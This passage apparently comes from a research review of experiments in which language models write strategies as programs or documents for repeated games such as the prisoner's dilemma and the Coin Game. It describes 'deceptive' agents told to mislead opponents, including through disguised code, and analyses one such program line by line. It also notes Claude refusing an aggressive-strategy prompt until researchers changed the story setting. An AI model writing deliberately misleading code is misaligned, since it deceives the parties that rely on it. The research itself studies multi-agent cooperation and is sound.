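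Risk does not justify the failure of the first two methods. Suppose an agent must choose at the start between playing a trigger strategy and always defecting. Over an expected 203 rounds, two trigger players would earn about 609 each, while a trigger player facing a permanent defector would lose 5. The trigger strategy is therefore the better choice if the agent thinks there is even a 1 percent chance that its partner plays it too. An agent that considers only the current round does not make this calculation.

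In CoopEval, however, models cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without planning software or instructions to expect cooperation. Even the version of Gemini that does not reason before answering scored 0.77. The studies used different models, prompts and payoffs, so it is unclear why their results differ. Kang also did not test the model with its ordinary reasoning switched on, so we don't know how much of the planning method's success came from the software.

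The planning agents also had the advantages that each played a copy of itself, both had received the same description of cooperative play, and the strategies they could choose from included a cooperative one. The experiments show that a language model with the right tools can carry out a conditional strategy once it expects one from its partner. They did not test whether two planning agents from different developers would form matching expectations on their own.

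## Experiments with language models that write their strategy in advance

A language model can also play a game by writing its strategy in advance. Researchers describe the game, ask the model for a complete strategy, and have a model turn the answer into a program. The program then plays every round without further input from the model that wrote the strategy. It can still respond to what it observes, so the model has committed to a rule rather than to particular actions. The researchers did not train any of the models below for these games or partners.

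Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, give two reasons for having models write their strategy in advance. In earlier work, models that chose one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move. Users can also read and test a program before they let it act.

### Strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Their default prompt described the game. Another prompt also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. A story prompt described a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, without game theory terms. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientific collaboration, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.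 They collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, prompt and attitude, and GPT-4o converted them all into Python code.

Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and the programs had access to all past moves. In each round, both programs scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0.

The cooperative and neutral strategies usually began by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99 percent of rounds, so GPT-4o wrote reciprocal rules even when the prompt didn't ask for cooperation. Its cooperative strategies also retaliated, cooperating in only 37 percent of rounds against aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies earned 2.09 per round in these matches, while a cooperative strategy in their place would have earned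 3.00.

### Selection and noise

Willis and colleagues studied selection with a Moran process. At each step, every agent plays every other agent, drawing a new strategy with its attitude for each match. A copy of one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, then replaces an agent picked at random. The process ends when only one attitude is left. The researchers conclude that the models have different biases, which affect how well aggression does against cooperation. In small populations, chance and the starting mix of attitudes also affect the result. In one illustration that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, the aggressive agents took over in 29 steps.

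The researchers also ran matches with noise, in which each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. The table shows average payoffs per round with the default prompt.

| Author and noise | Cooperative against cooperative | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no noise | 3.00 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o, noise | 2.62 | 2.17 | 1.69 | 1.52 |
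| Claude, no noise | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Claude, noise | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.51 |

These payoffs show which way selection would push a large population with only cooperative and aggressive agents. If x is the cooperative share, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies do better without noise when

3.00x + 1.55(1 − x) > 2.09x + 1.81(1 − x), or x > 0.22.

For Claude's strategies, the threshold is about 0.09. With noise, the cooperative strategies earn more at every share, so there is no threshold. With the other two prompts, they do so even without noise.

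Noise still lowers the payoff from cooperation, but less when the strategies are more forgiving. At this noise level, two unconditional cooperators would average 2.89 per round, two tit-for-tat players that forgive one defection in three would average 2.74, and two strict tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 with the default prompt and 2.74 with the story prompt, so they apparently forgave many accidental defections. Claude's averaged only 2.07 with the default prompt, less than strict tit-for-tat. This may be because Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compared their running total with the opponent's. A strategy that requires equal totals may keep retaliating long after an accidental defection. With the story prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.51, so the wording of the prompt also affects forgiveness.

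### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as programs for groups of up to 256 agents. Each model wrote 512 "selfish" and 512 "collective" strategies for each of three games, including a public goods game. The programs played 20 rounds and received the number of agents that had cooperated, but not their identities.

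The researchers then simulated users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, the populations ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs.

In the public goods game, contributors need a stronger response from others as the group grows. Each contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally among all n agents, so the contributor gets back 2/n. To break even, the contributor would have to prompt (n − 2)/2 further contributions from others, which is 1 in a group of 4 but 31 in a group of 64. Trigger strategies could produce such a strong response, but a single selfish member would then end cooperation for the whole group.

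Written strategies are easy to test for how they respond to other players' actions. Willis and colleagues ran a very thorough forced-deviation test, running every program on all 5,461 histories that its co-players could produce in the first six rounds of a four-player game. Gemini's selfish and collective strategies differed the least in all three games, so a user's choice of attitude had less effect on what Gemini wrote than on what the other models wrote.

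### Programs that read one another's code

The programs described so far could observe only moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also gave each program its opponent's source code, which makes the game a program game. They cite a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge to cooperation.

The researchers first tested whether models understand strategies written as code. A model was given one of 239 strategies written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they replaced almost every name in the code with random text. However, tit-for-tat and unconditional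 cooperation would both cooperate in all ten rounds, so a correct answer does not show that the model knows which of them would punish a defection.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 met for ten *meta-rounds*. In each one, both wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing, each model saw the results so far and the opponent's previous program. The new program received the opponent's current code as input. The agents had one of three objectives:

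- *Payoff maximisers* were told only to maximise their score.
- *Cooperative* agents were told to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deception, but to defend themselves against exploitation.
- *Deceptive* agents were told that they could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

The researchers used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid with one red and one blue coin. An agent earns 1 point for collecting either coin, but if it collects the coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

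All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited them to some extent, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. GPT-4o classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mainly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Payoff maximisers mixed defence and exploitation. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation the most and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

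In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly grew more complex. In both games, they used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards.

### One program, line by line

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one complete program, written by a deceptive agent for the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game. The program plays blue (B) against a payoff maximiser playing red (A). The strategy was to predict A's next move and choose the best response, while making the code look like a simple rule for grabbing nearby coins. The table describes the program from top to bottom.

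| Part of the program | What the code does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Takes in the board, both agents' past moves and both programs' code | The rest of the program uses only the board |
| Distance | Counts the steps between two squares on a 3 × 3 grid with connected edges | No two squares are more than two steps apart |
| Target | Picks an agent's own coin, unless that coin is more than one step away and the other coin is at least two steps closer | With such short distances, it almost always picks the agent's own coin |
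| Step | Finds the move that brings an agent closest to its target | |
| Score | Gives each agent 1 for its own coin and 2 for the other's, then subtracts A's score from B's | Taking the other's coin really changes the difference by 3 |
| Positions | Looks up both agents and both coins | |
| Loop | For each move B could make, predicts A's move and calculates the score | The call lists the two coins in the wrong order, so the predicted A heads for B's coin |
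| Last lines | Return the move with the highest score | If moves tie, the first on the list wins |

The error in the loop has no effect because of a larger error. The rule for predicting A's target never uses B's position, so the predicted move is the same whatever B does. The program therefore subtracts the same number from the score of every move, which cannot change how the moves rank.

Suppose A's coin is directly above B, and B's coin is directly to B's right, within A's reach. The program predicts that A will take B's coin, which counts as 2 for A. Moving up then scores 2 − 2 = 0, moving right scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the other moves score −2, so B moves up. Without the prediction, the scores would be 2, 1 and 0, and B would still move up.

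The program therefore amounts to a short rule: it takes A's coin if that coin is one step away, otherwise takes its own coin if that one is one step away, and otherwise makes the first move on the list. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner correctly describe the program as simulating its opponent's reply, but the simulation has no effect. The code also lacks the decoy function and misleading comments that the plan called for, so it looks like a simple rule for grabbing coins.

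The rule also doesn't serve the agent's objective very well. In the example, either coin would earn B 1 point, so taking A's coin makes A lose 2 points and gains B nothing extra. Since the program reacts only to the board, it is a state-reactive strategy. It doesn't reward cooperation or punish defection, and A cannot influence it by submitting different code.

One program cannot show how common such mistakes are. But the judge that classified the programs saw the plans as well as the code, so a label such as "exploitation attempt" may describe a model's plan rather than what its program did.

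### How close the programs came to equilibrium

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner looked for approximate program equilibria by simulating selection among the three types. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

This shows which of three instructions would survive against the other two, but other programs might do better, and in the prisoner's dilemma one clearly could. The models knew that each match lasted ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 each, but a program that cooperates nine times and defects in the last round earns 32 against tit-for-tat. A program could prevent this by checking the opponent's code for a planned final defection, but the models had largely stopped writing programs that read code.

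In a separate test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies. Two independently written programs played 20 rounds in each of ten runs. They cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. This approach may be a practical way around the need for identical code, but the test does not show whether comparing code caused the cooperation. The instructions also suggested falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat players would cooperate without reading any code. The researchers did not run a version in which the programs had no access to each other's code.

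### Writing a best reply to the other program

Lin and colleagues also let policies depend on one another through code, but only while the model is writing them. Two agents take turns updating their programs. While one agent's program stays fixed, o4-mini reads it, writes a program for the other agent, and revises that program using error messages and results from test games. The finished program does not receive the other's code. The procedure returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

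The researchers tested this in three simple games and a foraging task. The agents' interests coincide in all four. In the Climbing Game, both agents receive 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. In the foraging task, where two agents must pick up each piece of food together, some episodes came close to the best result, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages.

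The final programs for the Climbing Game always choose the first action and include comments with a request for the other agent to do the same. They are fixed plans, which are enough when neither agent could gain by deviating.

The same procedure could undo cooperation in a dilemma. Suppose B's program plays tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end and a high δ. Unconditional cooperation is one of A's best replies, so the model might write that program for A. B's best reply would then be to defect in every round, and A's best reply to that is to defect as well. Cooperation would last only if the model chose a reply that also punishes defection from among the equally profitable ones. Because the procedure returns the pair with the highest total, it could still report the earlier cooperative pair, even though B would gain by changing its program. Lin and colleagues did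 not test a dilemma.

### Strategies in ordinary language

In Glass's experiment, strategies are short documents in ordinary language rather than programs. A "dictator" either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all, and its strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires, but it does not choose a strategy of its own.

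An agent's payoff is the logarithm of 1 plus the amount it receives, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, as both dictator and recipient. A strategy that shares with any recipient that would share with it scored highest, at 59.06. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43. For each of these two, another strategy in the tournament did at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

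A different interpreter might have produced less cooperation. When two agents each share only if the other would, the interpreter has to resolve the circularity. Claude chose sharing, and explained in one case that reciprocal strategies like tit-for-tat cooperate when they meet. The cooperative outcome therefore came partly from Claude's reading of the documents. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so this reading was not peculiar to one model. But a single model judged both sides of every encounter, and agents that relied on different interpreters might sometimes reach conflicting readings.

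### Whether authors cooperate more than players

None of these studies had the same model both write strategies and choose moves in the same game. The closest comparison uses GPT-4o. Its neutral strategies almost always cooperated with each other, but when it chose moves in CoopEval, it often defected in the first round of two of the repeated games. However, CoopEval told the models to maximise their own points, those two games were not the prisoner's dilemma, and the expected number of rounds was 5 instead of 1,000. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

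Glass suggests that the models in CoopEval defected in single-round games partly because they could not read each other's strategies. The theory of program games makes this plausible, but his tournament cannot confirm it because its models only applied strategies they were given. A direct test would compare how the same model plays when it writes a program in advance and when it chooses every move, keeping the opponents, rules, payoffs and objective the same.

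Writing a strategy in advance forces a model to decide how to respond to a defection before one occurs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning may get little practice at responding to defections once they cooperate. But a model that writes its strategy in advance cannot correct a mistake during play. For example, the coin program makes the same arbitrary move whenever no coin is next to it, a problem that a model choosing each move might have noticed.

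How firmly the strategy binds its author also varies between the studies.

| Study | What the author sees before writing | What the strategy can respond to | When the author can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | The rules and an attitude | All past moves | Never, though selection replaces unsuccessful attitudes |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | The rules and an attitude | The number of cooperators in past rounds | Never, though users copy more successful ones |
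| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Past results and the opponent's last program | Past moves, the state of the game and the opponent's current code | After every ten rounds |
| Lin and colleagues | The opponent's current program | The history of the game | At its next turn to write |
| Glass | Not part of the experiment | The text of the recipient's strategy | Never |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents committed to a program for only ten rounds at a time, much like fishing agents with a short commitment period. Even if a program was written to reciprocate, the opponent could not be certain what the next program would do. The models used this freedom to adapt to their opponents. After the first meta-round, the judge found only 9.9 percent of programs unrelated to the opponent's previous one. As the programs relied less on the opponent's code during play, more of the adaptation took place between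 matches.

Rewriting the programs did not obviously destroy cooperation, since those for the prisoner's dilemma still became more like tit-for-tat. But it gave the models repeated chances to exploit what they had read, and the deceptive agents often tried to. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to let some pairs rewrite their programs and hold others to their first submissions.
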